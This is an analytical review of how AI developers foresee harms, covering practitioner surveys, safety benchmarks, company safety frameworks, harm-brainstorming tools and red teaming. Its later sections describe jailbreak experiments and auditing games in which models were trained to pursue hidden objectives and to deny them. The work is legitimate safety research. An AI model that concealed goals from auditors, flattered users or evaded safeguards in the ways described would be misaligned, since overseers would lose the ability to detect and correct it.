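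In the survey, 77% of respondents said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, and 37% named a lack of incentives. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so a manager who delays a product to investigate a possible harm may miss out on them. Another interviewee trusted that colleagues elsewhere in the company had already approved the tools. Everyone in a company can reasonably believe that somebody else is looking for problems, even if nobody is.

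Only 14% of respondents had done any red teaming or similar adversarial testing, whereas 47% had taken steps to protect private data. The survey was open to anyone who used generative AI in their daily work. Just under half of respondents described themselves as product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft advertisements has no product to test, so the 14% figure does not measure the share of AI products that go through red teaming.

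After adjusting for company size and industry, Smith and colleagues found that respondents whose organisations had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing. They describe this as making it 14 times more likely, which overstates the difference. If 4% of people without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 37% of people with a policy did, which is roughly nine times the rate. It is also uncertain whether the policies led to the testing, since a company that already takes safety seriously is likely to have both a policy and a testing programme.

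Much AI software is now built on a model that another organisation trained. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) studied the people who build such software, using 16 interviews, a survey of 86 practitioners and a comparison with 874 reports in the public AI Incident Database. These developers generally understood well how an AI component might fail. But their precautions were often inadequate at the start of a project, when they were preparing the work and choosing a model, which is also when it is easiest to change course. They complained of poor documentation and too little concrete guidance.

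That high awareness is compatible with the blind spots at IBM, because Gao and colleagues asked only about failures that cause immediate technical harm, such as leaked data or biased output. Both studies found developers attentive to ways their own software could malfunction. The accounts also agree on time pressure. The nine practitioners whom Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed about bias for *Beyond the Algorithm* described organisations that put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection, much as the academics had described the race to publish.

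### What 210 safety benchmarks test for

A published benchmark shows fairly directly what its makers thought worth looking for. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and placed 170 of them in the "known known" cell of the grid of known and unknown risks. They drew on papers from the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and from a preprint archive. They searched titles and abstracts for the word "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "red teaming", then read the abstracts and kept English-language papers that introduced a safety-related benchmark.

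The researchers coded these benchmarks in batches. After 160, they found no new kinds of method or risk in further batches of 10 to 15, and they continued to 210 to be sure. To settle the coding rules, two researchers first coded ten items separately, compared their labels and discussed every difference. The team then revised the rules and divided up all the benchmarks. A second person checked each coder's work, and the team discussed disagreements.

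The coders classified each benchmark by whether people already monitor the risk it measures and whether anyone has documented how that risk arises.

| Cell of the grid | Benchmarks | What a benchmark in this cell does |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | Measures a documented failure with a set procedure, such as fixed prompts that tend to produce toxic text |
| Known unknowns | 33 | Searches for new forms of an expected failure, for example by rewriting prompts automatically until one gets past a model's safeguards |
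| Unknown knowns | 5 | Tests for a problem that specialists understand but safety testers neglect, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | Explores a model's behaviour and finds something that nobody had predicted |

The last cell lists two benchmarks. In one, Perez and colleagues used test questions written by language models to uncover sycophancy more than two years before OpenAI's flattering update. The other, LLMArena, placed several AI agents in a shared environment, where they began to follow one another like a herd.

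Surprises are so rare partly because of how the benchmarks are designed. The makers of 186 of the benchmarks fixed the test data in advance, and 143 of the benchmarks tested only single exchanges with a model. Such a test cannot detect a harm that develops over a long conversation, such as a user's growing reliance on a chatbot's approval.

Yu and colleagues ask readers, with good reason, to treat their counts as "indicative trends". Their stopping rule showed that more reading was unlikely to turn up new kinds of benchmark, but not that the proportions were right. Their description of the coding gives no figure for agreement between coders, although they advise benchmark makers to report one. Some placements also depend on timing. Sycophancy was a surprise in 2022, but a new benchmark for it today would belong with the known knowns. Moving three benchmarks into the last cell would have more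 than doubled its total, but no plausible number of such changes would overturn a majority of 170.

A more serious limit is that the search would have missed most work in which researchers let testers explore a model freely or audit it for hidden behaviour, because they usually don't call the result a benchmark. The review therefore shows that benchmarks seldom look for unforeseen harms, but not how much effort researchers put into finding them by other means. Yu and colleagues disagree that a fixed test is the wrong tool for finding such harms. They point out that people who measure what models can do keep extending their benchmarks to cover new areas, and they see more reason to do so for safety, where an undiscovered failure can hurt someone.

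### What companies promise to look for

The most powerful AI models come from companies that publish frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledged it, and 100% if the company met the highest possible standard.

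One criterion was whether the company commits to a process, such as open-ended red teaming, for finding kinds of risk it has not already named. Nine companies scored 0% and the other three scored no more than 10%. Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the 12 described how it would search for them. Most frameworks cover two to four areas, typically cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI.

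Scores were generally low, with a median of 18% and a high of 34%, which Anthropic received. Companies could improve on most subjects by copying one another. A framework that combined the best provisions from all 12 would score 54% overall, but it would score only 10% on the search for new kinds of risk because no company has better provisions for that.

An early version of OpenAI's framework set up a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new categories of risk and admitted that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI's current framework, like Meta's, has criteria for deciding which risks to track, including that a risk must be plausible and measurable. These criteria are reasonable for a company that wants to set a threshold and act when a model crosses it, but they work badly for discovering risks, because people cannot measure a harm until somebody has described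 it.

Some companies promise more for the period after release, which Stelling and colleagues scored separately. Meta and Cohere each received 50% for their processes for identifying new areas of risk once a model is in use. Meta plans workshops and exercises to imagine new threats but does not say how often it will hold them, and Cohere monitors mainly for security vulnerabilities. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this criterion too.

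A company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in its research in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because they could not tell whether the practice had continued. xAI, by contrast, released Grok 4 without the accompanying report that readers expected from its framework. Because the scores reflect whether a commitment exists, a company could also satisfy a criterion with a process that works poorly. Many scores involve judgement, although Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780.

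SaferAI had an interest in the results because it had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. One of the assessors, Siméon Campos, had also led the work from which they took their criteria. Neither connection does much to undermine the finding about new risks, on which G42 did almost as badly as everyone else. The criterion for new risks requires only some process for finding what is missing from a list, so the objection that standards from nuclear power are too demanding for a young industry hardly applies to it.

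The frameworks keep changing. Google DeepMind and xAI both weakened some commitments when they revised theirs during the assessment. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 version. In February 2026 the company issued a new version, with a long public explanation, that dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues have not scored that version, so their figures cover 2025 and don't reflect what Anthropic promises now.

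### Unforeseen or ignored

When an AI system causes an unanticipated harm, either nobody thought of it or somebody did and the organisation carried on. Boyarskaya and colleagues emphasise failures of imagination. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Unsafe at any AUC*, based on decades of research into industrial and engineering disasters. They argue that the hazards behind such disasters were well known, and that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. They call it a misconception that these disasters are freak accidents arising from unforeseeable interactions.

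Kroll and colleagues' best cases are the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. A few engineers had warned repeatedly that launching Challenger below the rockets' designed temperature range was dangerous, but NASA and its contractor were under pressure and went ahead. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. Kroll and colleagues see the same conditions in the AI industry, including constant haste, rewards for releasing products and safety reviewers who cannot veto a launch.

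What a company should do depends on which view is right, and courts may ask a similar question when deciding liability for a harm. If imagination is the problem, a company should bring in more critics. Kroll and colleagues also favour critics, but warn that they achieve little without independence, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. In experiments on group discussion, an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was insincere or the rest of the group regarded it as an exercise. An organisation has to agree beforehand which objections will stop a launch, or it will argue about each one afresh under deadline pressure.

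Their evidence, however, is more mixed than their conclusion. They list "limited imagination around what could go wrong" among the reasons organisations underestimate risk. In their account of Chernobyl, the parts of the reactor worked as the designers had imagined, and the disaster came from how they interacted. Their main AI example is the health-care algorithm that ranked patients by cost, whose developers had worried about bias but failed to foresee its source.

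A hazard may also be "known" to one engineer but a complete surprise to the person who approves the launch. Knowledge of the shuttle's weakness was scattered across teams at NASA and its contractors. Investigators who spend years on a famous disaster in an organisation with thousands of staff are also likely to find that somebody had worried about almost anything. To judge how much such warnings mean, as with the unease of OpenAI's testers, somebody would need to count the ignored warnings in comparable projects that turned out well.

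The surveys contain evidence that designers sometimes foresee harms without acting on them and sometimes fail to foresee them. The vulnerable tool at IBM was a known danger that nobody fixed, and the developer who postponed dealing with the risk of exploiting users' trust had clearly thought of it. OpenAI's abandoned workstream suggests that companies lack a process for finding new risks for some reason other than not having thought of one. But the researcher whose prototype attracted a million hostile inputs seems to have been astonished. Nine of the IBM developers said that the field was too new to have established practices or clear responsibilities, so they had to judge for themselves which harms mattered.

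Much of the testimony fits a third explanation better than either of these. People did not foresee harms because they never looked for them, and they never looked because nobody gave them the time, a method or a reason to. Do and colleagues reach a similar view using Merton's list of causes. They found ignorance in researchers who did not know how to anticipate consequences, and the "imperious immediacy of interest" in researchers who wanted to publish. The second contributes to the first. A harm is both unforeseen and neglected if somebody would have found it in an afternoon, had their employer wanted them to look.

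Interviews cannot establish how often each explanation is true. People cannot report a harm that never occurred to them, so an interviewer can detect what they missed only by comparing their answers with another list, as Lee and colleagues did with the public's worries. Hindsight also distorts people's memories, and they have reasons to prefer some explanations. Someone who dismissed a warning may say that no one could have known, and someone who never considered the harm may blame a deadline.

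Dated records would be much better evidence. If a company kept a list of every risk that staff raised before a release, including those it rejected, researchers could compare the list with the harms that followed and see which had never been raised and which had been raised but rejected. The interview studies did not follow their participants' projects to make this comparison. An experiment could test part of the question more quickly by giving designers time and prompts while leaving their other incentives unchanged. If they then named many more harms, a lack of attention or method had been holding them back. If they could already name the harms without help, the problem would be what their organisations do with the answers.

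## Experiments with tools that help designers think of harms

If designers miss harms because they have no method for finding them, a tool that supplies one should help, even if nothing else about their jobs changes. Researchers have built several such tools since 2023 and tested whether people who use them name more harms.

Designers have strong reasons to try to foresee harms before they build a product, because changes are cheapest then and nobody has yet been hurt. Sometimes they only need to know about past failures. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) lists failures that companies repeated years after a competitor's had made the news. In 2015 Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, and a search of old news would have warned Meta of this risk before its own software labelled videos of Black men as primates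 in 2021.

Many designers also give little thought to harms to begin with. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) first spoke to ten Google employees who write prompts for AI applications. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did.

### How the tools work

In AHA!, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI" (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), the user describes a planned system, say one that screens job applicants, and chooses some ways it might misbehave, such as rejecting a qualified person. A language model suggests who might be affected, including hiring managers and applicants' families. AHA! arranges these groups and misbehaviours in a grid and writes a short scenario for each cell. In one, the reader is an applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected, and has to complete a sentence that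 begins "you may be harmed because". Paid crowd workers and a language model both complete the sentence, and the design team reviews their answers.

*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) shows users harms that have already happened. The researchers collected 42,405 articles about social media, voice assistants and virtual reality from four technology magazines. A classifier discarded articles whose titles did not suggest harm, and the language model GPT-3.5 read the remaining 26,628 and kept the 2,616 that discussed undesirable consequences. GPT-3.5 then summarised each consequence and assigned it to one of ten areas of life, such as health or politics. Users browse the summaries and can open the original articles. When the researchers checked 50 summaries, 42 were accurate. The model chose the same area of life as the researchers only 38% of the time, and they often disagreed because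 a consequence fitted several areas.

Farsight combines both approaches inside the program where a designer writes prompts. It converts the prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and is similar for texts about similar things. It compares this with the embeddings of more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database, and a warning symbol shows how many are close enough to be relevant. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with up to 30 headlines and several possible uses of the application, each with a possible harm. A language model drafts the uses and sorts them into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses. The designer can then open a tree diagram that branches from the application to its uses, then to the people affected, then to the harms. The language model drafts the branches, and the designer can edit, delete or add to them.

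The warning symbol is poorly suited to flagging unanticipated harms because it becomes more prominent when an application resembles many reported failures. An application unlike anything in the news gets an inconspicuous symbol whether or not it is safe.

RiskLens, described by Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, uses more than the wording of a report to find relevant incidents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describes each product and each past incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of user. A ranking model then scores how relevant an incident is to a product:

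score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they do not. The term *s* is the similarity of their descriptions, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The weights (β) and the constant *b* come from training on 40,000 product-incident pairs that GPT-4o had rated for relevance. A shared type of technology (weight 1.178) counts more than twice as much as a shared way of interacting with the product, such as by voice (weight 0.489).

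RiskLens shows the five incidents with the highest scores. A language model then writes a scenario in which something similar happens to the new product, and suggests remedies. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens retrieved an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. The products are very different, but both hold information that people expect to stay private.

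### Farsight's experiment

Wang and colleagues' experiment with 42 Google employees is the best test of whether such a tool improves people's own ability to foresee harms. All the participants had experience writing prompts, and half were software engineers. On average, they rated their knowledge of responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5. Each completed three or four tasks, in which they tried to name as many harms as possible, including the most likely and the most severe.

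| Task | AI feature | Help | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email summariser | None | 10 minutes |
| 2 | Classifier for toxic text | One of three tools | 25 minutes |
| 3 | Article summariser | None | 10 minutes |
| 4 (28 people only) | Maths tutor | A different tool | 25 minutes |

The researchers assigned participants at random, as far as their schedules allowed, to six groups of seven. The groups differed in which tools they used and whether they did the fourth task. In the second task, 14 people used Farsight, 14 used a lighter version without the tree diagram, and 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on modelling harms with a published taxonomy.

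The most useful comparison is between the first and third tasks, because nobody had help with either. People who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms in the third task than in the first. Those who had used the lighter version named 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer. This supports the view that designers overlook harms partly because they lack a method. Practice alone does not explain the increases, since the guide group had just as much of it. Wang and colleagues compared each group's change with zero rather than with the other groups' changes, but the gap is large enough that they would probably have found a difference by comparing the groups directly.

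Seven people with experience of responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, then rated the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool each participant had used. Neither average likelihood nor average severity changed significantly in any group, but the ratings were so noisy that they could easily hide a decline in quality. The raters barely agreed, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When a participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, the three people who rated that harm put its likelihood at 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. If average severity did hold steady, people who named three more harms probably also named a greater number of severe ones.

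The increase in the number of harms participants identified is better supported, but it may not last or extend to other products. The third task closely resembled the first and came immediately after participants had used the tool. Nobody tested them a month later or on a product very different from a summariser.

Recordings of participants thinking aloud suggest how their approach changed. Before using a tool, most began with ways the software could fail. After using any of the three tools, more of them began with who would use the software and for what. Full Farsight had the largest effect on whether participants considered people who never use the product, and harms that lead to further harms. Wang and colleagues write that the full version was more effective than the lighter one "across all measures", but by their own counts, users of the lighter version improved slightly more.

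When participants had a tool to help them, they listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This is weaker evidence of better foresight, because many of those harms were suggestions from the language model that participants only had to select.

### The other evaluations

Pang and colleagues asked nine computer scientists to list undesirable consequences of technology in their own fields. The participants named an average of 6.11 from memory, then added 3.88 by searching online and another 7.00 with BLIP. They spent longer with BLIP, which explains part of the difference, but they also found new consequences faster with it, at about 0.67 a minute compared with 0.47 by searching. Everyone used the methods in the same order, so the study cannot show what a second round of searching would have added. Pang and colleagues also did not test the participants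 again without BLIP, so the participants may have copied good examples without getting better at thinking of their own.

In a second study, six doctoral students used BLIP for their own projects and bookmarked an average of 7.67 relevant articles in about 13 minutes. One student was building a model that adapted to users' preferences and had not expected this to have any consequences. After reading about the risks of excessive personalisation, the student said the team should perhaps think more about the feature. Three students said they would use BLIP for future projects and three were neutral, some because they did not see considering social consequences as their job.

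Buçinca and colleagues tried AHA! on systems for hiring, lending, content moderation, monitoring workplace messages and diagnosing disease. They collected 4,113 responses from 98 crowd workers and the language model GPT-3, and judged only 7% of the responses not meaningful. The combined responses covered a wider range of harms than those from either source alone. For workplace monitoring, they covered about 19 kinds of harm per affected group, compared with about 14 from each source. But the combined set was also about twice as large, and doubling the responses from a single source would probably have added some new kinds of harm too.

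In interviews, nine professionals with experience of responsible AI brainstormed harms before seeing AHA!'s results. All nine then found sensible harms there that they believed they would have missed. One had forgotten about content moderators, despite knowing how stressful their work is.

Feffer and colleagues tested a simpler approach, in which people read about past incidents. The participants were university students with a background in machine learning who had chosen a course on its effects on society. In an 80-minute class, each student browsed ten entries in the AI Incident Database and studied one, noting who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then found an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. Questionnaires before and after the class suggested that students came to better understand how serious AI harms are and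 felt more urgency about safe design and accountability. The study had no comparison class, and it measured awareness of AI harms, which may not be enough for students to see how their own products could cause harm.

Tang and colleagues mainly tested whether RiskLens finds relevant incidents. Relevance matters because some Farsight users had complained that its news reports had little to do with their prompts. For 50 products, the researchers compared RiskLens's choices with those of a simpler method that ranked incidents only by the similarity of their descriptions. GPT-4o judged the choices without being told which method had made them, and preferred RiskLens's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). On a sample of 150 products from the 20 months after the training data ended, it preferred RiskLens's in 128 cases (85.3%).

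These figures are hard to interpret because GPT-4o had also assigned the features and supplied the ratings used to train the ranking model, so RiskLens may just have learned to match GPT-4o's ratings. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is somewhat reassuring but not an independent check. Tang and colleagues later added 13 features based on users' comments, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and RiskLens's success rate rose to 91.4%. But they had also changed the judging criteria to reflect the same comments, so the increase does not show that RiskLens's choices improved.

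The comments came from 21 people with experience of AI, who drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no control group and no independent ratings of the plans. Most people would probably think a plan had improved after another hour or two of work on it, whatever tool they had used. One participant said that citing real incidents made a judgement "feel more defensible", but this doesn't show that the judgement was right.

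### What the tools would find for an email summariser

Suppose a team is building an assistant that summarises a worker's incoming email. The tools could plausibly suggest harms like these:

| Approach | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| Combining affected people with errors (AHA!) | A summary omits a complaint, and a customer who has never heard of the assistant waits weeks for a reply |
| Imagining high-stakes uses (Farsight) | A doctor uses the assistant for patients' messages, and it leaves out a symptom |
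| Imagining misuses (Farsight) | A manager uses it on employees' email to find out who is unhappy |
| Browsing past consequences (BLIP) | Workers come to rely on summaries and stop checking the original messages |
| Transferring a past incident (RiskLens) | One worker's summaries appear in another worker's account |

A team that thought mainly about its users could easily have forgotten the customer and the patient. But the tools derive all these harms from the team's description of the product. If the team says the assistant can only read email, when somebody has also given it permission to delete messages, the tools will start from a wrong description, as they would have with Anthropic's supposedly offline hacking tests.

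The description also leaves out how the team trains the assistant. If the team rewards summaries that users like, the assistant may learn to leave out bad news, much as ChatGPT learned to flatter. A language model might suggest this risk now that flattery is a well-known problem, but the words "summarises email" don't hint at it.

Other omissions come from the tools' own categories. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that AHA! looks for harms from faulty system behaviour, so it can miss harms from malicious use or from a system that works as intended. For example, a perfectly accurate summariser might lead an employer to double everyone's workload. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) adds AI suggestions to an online whiteboard, but its prompt instructs GPT-4.1 to label each new risk with one of six established categories. The model could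 therefore put a new kind of harm under an old label, as a filter can.

### Harms named and harms prevented

These studies counted the harms people listed or asked what people thought they had gained. None followed a product to see whether its designers prevented any harm. If a team has time to deal with only five harms, naming three more helps only if at least one of them is a higher priority than one of the original five. The severity ratings in Farsight's experiment are too unreliable to show whether this happens.

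A longer list also takes longer to review. AHA! collected about 820 responses per system, which would take nearly 14 hours to read at one minute each. Several of the professionals worried that AHA! replaced the problem of thinking of harms with the problem of sorting through them. A longer list can also still omit harms, though its length may persuade managers that nothing is missing.

A team can avoid some of this work by first asking whether to build the product. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) analysed 774 examples of AI, about a third of them harmful, and developed seven charts that compare how well a model must perform with how well it realistically can. For example, a rough transcript is good enough for voicemail but not for a court. If a model's realistic performance falls far short of what the product needs, a team can abandon the idea without listing everything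 that errors might cause. The approach excludes deliberate misuse, and Saxena and colleagues have so far tried it on six case studies, not with teams choosing what to build.

Scholars of *anticipatory governance*, which aims to guide new technologies while they are still easy to change, reply that the objection mistakes the purpose of anticipation. The political scientist David Guston, for example, treats it more as building the capacity to respond than as predicting what will happen. A team might discuss a hundred harms that never occur and still learn who depends on its product, whom to call when it fails and how to switch it off.

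Farsight's experiment offers a little support for this. Without being asked, some participants began to think about remedies for the toxic-text classifier. Two said people should be able to appeal if it removed their posts, and two others wanted humans to review its decisions. Appeals, like a complaints address, can correct errors that nobody listed. But another participant felt "vulnerable" after reading about misuses that seemed impossible to stop.

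Wang and colleagues conclude that such tools should suggest remedies along with harms, since people learn to ignore warnings they cannot act on. Buçinca and colleagues would keep harms and remedies separate, because people who start working on a solution tend to stop looking for other problems. A team could follow both pieces of advice by listing harms first and discussing remedies later.

A tool that drafts harms for people might weaken their ability to think of harms themselves, instead of strengthening it. Some of the professionals who tried AHA! wanted teams to think for themselves first, so that they "learn to flex this muscle". People were better at thinking of harms on their own after using Farsight, which suggests that its help did not immediately weaken this ability. But no study has measured whether teams that use these tools notice real problems sooner or stop them faster, as they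 should if the tools make them better at responding.

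## Controlled tests of red teaming and auditing without a list

The tools for imagining harms start from a description of a product, so they miss whatever the description leaves out. Red teamers and auditors examine the system itself and can find faults that nobody thought to describe. Their success rate is hard to measure because they don't know how many faults they missed. Some researchers have therefore planted faults in models and asked investigators to find them without being told what they were.

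### How a red-teaming exercise runs

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs red teaming exercises with outside testers. Staff first choose which areas to test, which largely determines whom they recruit. Their priorities for the language model GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 they were more concerned with misinformation and bias. Ideally, each area comes with starting questions about what the risk is, who would suffer from it and who would cause it.

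Staff then decide which version of the system the testers will use. An early version without safeguards suits a search for new kinds of risk because testers can see what the underlying model can do. However, developers may have changed the model by the time they read the findings. After release, testers can examine exactly what the public uses, but the public may run into a problem before the testers do.

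Testers get written instructions covering the system, its safeguards, the priorities and how to record results. The interface also affects what they find. An ordinary chat window lets them explore freely, while a data-labelling form leads them through set tasks. They usually record the prompt, the reply, a category, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating.

Afterwards, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they have to decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. They also turn some of the testers' prompts into automated tests, which they can easily run again on later models.

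Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that exercises last from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some automated searches stop after a fixed number of queries, and others stop when the results stop changing. Running out of time gives no evidence about what remains to be found. Stable results are slightly better evidence, but they show only that this team has stopped finding problems with this search method.

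### Where the list comes in

A list of harm categories can shape a red-teaming exercise before testing starts. A company worried about biology recruits biologists, who are good at noticing biological risks. The same categories appear in the instructions, the reporting form and the policies that staff apply afterwards. A tester who notices something odd may not report it if no category fits.

In an open-ended exercise, the organisers set a broad aim, let testers explore as they choose and ask them to report anything that worries them. This can reveal unexpected problems. For example, red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues cite this as the discovery of a new risk, and OpenAI then built safeguards and tests for it. But this is a single success that the company selected, so it doesn't show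 how often free exploration finds anything.

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 exercises and methods that relied on people and 190 that relied on automated attacks. The instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to long taxonomies that defined every category. To test the effect of wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite each of five real sets of instructions for three areas of harm at three levels of detail. The least detailed version named only an area, such as physical harm. The middle version named a subdivision, such as loss of life, and the most detailed added one example.

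That produced 45 sets of instructions. A small AI model followed each set to write 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five target models. Another model judged whether each of the 20,812 usable replies was harmful.

| Instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Name only an area of harm | 18.3% |
| Name a subdivision of the area | 16.1% |
| Add one specific harm | 17.3% |
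| Define what counts as harm | 15.1% (18.7% without a definition) |
| Include worked examples | 21.7% (14.4% without examples) |

The rise at the most detailed level came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions named the target more precisely. The same patterns appeared when the researchers used a stronger commercial model as the attacker or the target.

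Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise's coverage is "a design decision". That seems right, but their experiment supports it only indirectly. They counted successful attacks, not kinds of harm, so an instruction could score well by leading the attacker to repeat one effective attack. The figures for definitions and examples depend on five original texts that also differed in other ways, and the differences between levels of detail are small. The experiment does illustrate that success rates depend on the harm the organisers name, so a low rate in one area can't be used to predict the rate in areas nobody attacked.

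### Opening the exercise to the public

One way to look beyond a developer's own categories is to bring in people who don't share them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, October 2025) describes three exercises that Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit, helped run in late 2024. The first two involved the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one through its testing programme and the other through its published list of risks.

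| Exercise | Testers | What they looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Online pilot, United States | 457 people; any adult resident could enrol | Harmful advice from a meal planner, mistakes by a travel adviser, spoilers from a film and television guide |
| CAMLIS, a security conference | Two teams drawn from the pilot's 30 highest scorers | Six categories of risk from NIST's list, in office software |
| Singapore and the wider region | People working across nine countries and languages | Cultural and linguistic bias |

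Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own testers know too much about how it built the system, favour the company's categories over those that users might choose, and are often too similar to one another. Published lists of harms don't solve this, because they are too general to reflect what people in a particular place would find dangerous or offensive. Public exercises could also help small companies that build on other people's models and cannot afford a red team. In *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) draw on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. They go further, asking who gets to define problematic behaviour, and want the public to have a role beyond attacking systems that companies have already built.

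In the best-known result, participants at the conference found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, some of which involved writing in languages other than English, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. The organisers' full report never appeared, and people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

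These were 139 new routes to harms that were mostly on NIST's list already, not 139 new kinds of harm. All three exercises brought in outsiders but still told them what to look for. The conference came closest to an open-ended search because the organisers also asked testers to judge the list itself, and testers reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. It remains plausible that outsiders find more than an in-house team, but to show this, somebody would have to give both groups the same systems and the same amount of time.

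### Planting a fault to test the testers

Planting a fault in a model makes that kind of comparison possible. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and keeps the details secret. A second group investigates the model, and the first group then checks the second group's findings against the planted fault. Researchers call this an *auditing game*.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its designers had not intended, then trained it further to conceal this goal. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies,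 so the fourth team may have failed more because of limited access than lack of skill.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging for an open-ended search, but four teams and one fault are too few to give a success rate. People can't play again once they know the answer, and skilled auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an attempt to avoid both problems by having AI agents play the same game many times.

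A single agent uncovered the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The agents also relied on tools for searching the model's training data and examining its internal workings, which an outside tester with only a chat window would not have. Because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, these figures may somewhat overstate its ability.

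Another of the company's agents holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, looking for any behaviour that seems worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to read.

### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

To compare auditing tools on many faults, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some were easy to see, such as constant flattery or growing more excitable during a conversation. Others appeared only in certain circumstances. One model made up citations when users asked for sources on AI safety, one subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gave Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally.

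The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies of the model on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. These models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The researchers therefore trained each model not to admit it, either by only showing it discreet replies or by a tougher method that also penalised revealing ones. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging admissions produced 56 models.

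The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it submitted ten guesses, and another model checked whether any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each pairing of target model and tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool.

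| What the agent had in addition to chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many varied beginnings of texts and collects the target's continuations | 58.0% |
| Two other tools that use a helper model to vary the prompts | 53.2% and 51.6% |
| Ready-made test conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the target's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

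Without the helper models, the agent had the same three techniques but had to write its own prompts, and it did no better than with chat alone.

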